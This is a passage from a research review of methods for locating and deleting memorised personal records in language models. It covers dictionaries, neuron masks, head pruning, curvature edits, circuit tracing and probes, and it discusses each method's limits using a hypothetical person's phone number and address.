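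This suggests that a dictionary could fail on a personal record in two ways. If the model has a direction for Jane Roe's number but the dictionary has no feature for it, the missing contribution lies along that single direction, and a larger dictionary or better-chosen training text could help. If the information is in the nonlinear error, adding features may not recover it. Engels and colleagues did not examine memorised text, so nobody knows which failure is more common for records.

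Deng, Jin and colleagues suggest in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* that dictionaries also struggle with a component of activations that is active almost all the time, occupies only a few dimensions and doesn't suit sparse features. They add a small linear component alongside the dictionary to represent it. One person's record is unlikely to be in that component because it would hardly ever be active, but representing the component separately might leave more of the dictionary free for rare information.

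### Switching off neurons and attention heads

Before researchers applied dictionaries to personal data, they searched for it in individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in two GPT-Neo models a mask that could switch it off. They trained the masks to make personal details improbable and keep other text probable while switching off as few neurons as possible. The personal details were names and email addresses from the Enron emails, and people, places, dates and laws from European court cases.

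On the Enron data, the masks reduced the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on personal details from 52.2% to 17.7%, and its accuracy on other text from 67.1% to 63.2%. Eliminating nearly all memorisation of the court cases required switching off about 3.5% of neurons, but accuracy on other text began to fall when 2% were off. The selected neurons were spread almost evenly across the layers.

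The neurons that Chen and colleagues selected with trained masks were specific to a type of data. Two masks trained on different samples of dates selected many of the same neurons, while masks for different categories overlapped less. The researchers did not test masks for individual people, so a mask for Jane Roe's address alone might behave differently.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs? A Tale of Two Benchmarks*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) designed two tests of whether five localisation methods can find where a model stores information. In the first, they planted new information by changing only a small, known set of weights, then checked whether each method could find those weights. In the second, they switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how well this deleted a passage the model had memorised in ordinary training. The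 methods ranked similarly on both tests, and those adapted from pruning did well. But even the best method selected neurons that were not specific to a single memorised sequence.

The first test has a known correct answer, which most experiments on memorisation lack. But ordinary training doesn't confine a passage to a small set of weights, so a method could succeed on planted text and fail on a real record. The second test uses real memorisation but scores a location by the effect of switching it off, which general damage to the model can also produce. Both tests used sequences of text, and neither measured whether a method could separate one person's details from another's.

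Studies also disagree about which part of a model to examine. Huang and colleagues note in their study of verbatim memorisation that some earlier work located memorised text in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, while other work located it in attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads without looking for memorisation at all. They trained a switch for each head and removed as many heads as they could without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of thousands of memorised sequences and counted how many it continued exactly for another 32. The results for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, were:

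| Heads removed | Sequences recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| 729 of 1,200, chosen by the switches | 473 | 9.16 |
| 729 of 1,200, chosen at random | 330 | 146.82 |

Removing random heads suppressed even more recitation but ruined the model's predictions. This is the problem that random-direction controls reveal in feature suppression.

Removing the chosen heads did less damage on the text used to choose them, but that is a favourable test. Perplexity improved after the switches removed 61% of the heads, which suggests that they partly adapted the model to Wikipedia articles. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using a second benchmark, the switches removed a different set, and recitation again fell substantially. They conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads.

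Recitation could fall this far without the model losing the text. The gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised sequences, and from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. A moderate loss of confidence at each step can stop most exact recitations. With a longer prompt of 50 tokens, the pruned model still recited 1,103 of 4,800 sequences. None of these tests involved personal records, and the method cannot select one.

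### Ranking weight directions by curvature

Researchers can use loss curvature to look for memorisation in a model's weights without a list of memorised texts. The curvature along a direction in the weights measures how sharply the model's prediction error bends upwards as the weights move that way. Individual memorised examples tend to have high curvature in a few directions, but these directions differ between examples, so they look flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples.

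Suppose each of 1,000 memorised texts has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the others' directions. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that all the texts use, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts those used for general skills near the top and those used for memorised texts near the bottom.

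*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* applies this idea to weight matrices. It uses about 20 million tokens of text to find the main directions in the inputs to each matrix, and the main directions in the gradients, which measure how changes in the matrix's output affect the loss. Each pair of directions gets a score:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average squared size of the inputs along direction $j$, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared size of the gradients along direction $i$. The method keeps just enough of the highest-scoring pairs to account for a chosen share of the total score, and removes the rest of the matrix.

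In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the researchers edited three late layers and kept 60% of the total score. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of famous historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A competing method, which trains the model to suppress known passages, reduced recitation of the training passages to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations, which it had not been trained to suppress.

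The curvature edit therefore affects memorised texts that nobody listed, which is part of what the discovery test requires. But it doesn't reveal what those texts are. The researchers also used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of the original on logic tests, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it set out every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, better than rare ones. Its accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

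This pattern suggests that the edit would also remove many personal records, which resemble rare facts, but only by damaging recall of rare facts in general. The researchers tested long passages and quotations, not phone numbers or addresses, and studied memorisation in aggregate. Deleting Jane Roe's number would require finding the weight directions that matter for it, and the averaging discards, by design, the information about which directions belong to which text.

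### Tracing the connections behind recall

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits that start a memorised passage and circuits that continue it. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model completed exactly from the first 50 tokens. They then shortened each opening until the model no longer followed the original, to find the point where one more token would have kept it reproducing the passage.

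To study how recall starts, they compared these shortened openings with similar, unmemorised text that led the model to predict the same next token. To study how recall continues, they extended the same opening with either the memorised token or the model's preferred alternative. For each connection, they estimated how much the output would change if the connection carried the signal from one text while the model processed the other. They kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the full model's performance on the task.

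These circuits contained at most 5% of the model's connections. Circuits that could start recall could also continue it, but others could only continue it. For personal data, this supports the firing test's focus on the token just before an address begins.

Lasy and colleagues also tested the circuits on computer code, the Enron emails and general web pages. The circuits that blocked recall worked on all these kinds of text, but the success of those that triggered it depended more on the kind. That may be because general disruption is enough to block recall. The circuits describe recall of many passages at once, and the Enron test did not look for individual people's addresses. Some of the Wikipedia passages were formulaic biographies of athletes, which a model might partly guess.

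In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) applied the same scoring method to personal data. They fine-tuned several models, including three versions of GPT-2, on European human rights cases. They compared sentences from the cases with copies in which they replaced a name, place or nationality. They then disabled the connections that scored highly for all three types.

With GPT-2 Medium, the share of the training data's personal details that appeared in 10,000 generated texts fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. The researchers excluded details the model could already produce before fine-tuning. But they counted a generated place or nationality as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even if the text didn't connect it with the right person. Many of these details would not be personal records in the sense used here.

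PATCH can't isolate a record because it is designed to keep only connections shared by all three types of data. A variant could compare Jane Roe's number with other people's numbers and keep the connections that mattered only for hers. Lee and colleagues also recommend tracing circuits to find better candidates for suppression, but the published circuits don't yet show that any connections are specific to a single record.

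### Can recall be narrow if storage is spread out?

A record spread over millions of weights could still pass through one direction in the activations. Suppose training adds the following matrix to a layer's weights:

$$\Delta W = u v^{T}$$

With $u=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, all four entries of $\Delta W$ are nonzero, but adding $\Delta W$ changes the output only along $u$, and only when the input has a component along $v$. Similarly, in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, training could change all 16.8 million weights and still affect the activations along just one direction. So a record-level feature may still exist even though neuron masks and head pruning failed to isolate a record.

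A model can also keep text stored in its weights after it stops recalling it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed complex sequences that two models had apparently seen only once. Some seemed forgotten at one stage of training but returned later, although the models had not seen them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring some back. Two of the published examples are a chat channel's automatic help message and a website disclaimer. Reworded copies of both could easily have existed elsewhere, so it is less certain that the models saw each sequence only once than that recall can return. For Jane Roe, a suppressed or inactive direction would be weak evidence that the weights no longer contained her number.

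A direction in a model's activations that indicates memorisation may not be one the model uses to recall the text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of memorised texts, mainly software licences and standard web text, from those of reworded versions. They tested each classifier on a text left out of its training. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, they then removed the classifier's direction from the activations at one layer. The classifier's advantage over a control comparison fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the texts, and the average probability of each correct token fell by at most about 11%.

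The evidence of training that detectors find in a dictionary's reconstruction error could be a similar by-product, one that reveals that the model has seen a document but doesn't help the model reproduce it. Part of the signal in Rupa and Andy's experiment didn't depend on training, since a model with random weights showed more than half of the average advantage.

Their clearest case of narrow recall comes from a four-layer network that they trained to reproduce one sentence. A single attention head out of 32 controlled the recall. Editing that head, which held 0.76% of the network's parameters, reduced the probability of recall from 1 to about 0.0001, yet a classifier could still detect the memorised sentence perfectly. Training on only this task puts little pressure on a network to spread recall across many heads, so the result shows that recall can be this narrow but is weaker evidence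 about large language models.

At the end of a model, recall always passes through a few directions, but these correspond to tokens, not people. If Jane Roe's address begins with "jan", the direction that makes this token likely is the same one the model uses to begin many other words. A record-level direction would have to appear earlier, after the model has connected the prompt with her record and before it has reduced the result to a choice of token.

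Researchers could look for such a direction by comparing two copies of a model, only one of which was trained on her record. At the token before the address, they could find the few directions along which the copies' activations differ most, then remove only those differences from the copy trained on her record. If that copy stopped producing her address but still produced other people's, recall of her record would depend on those few directions, even if the record were stored across many weights.
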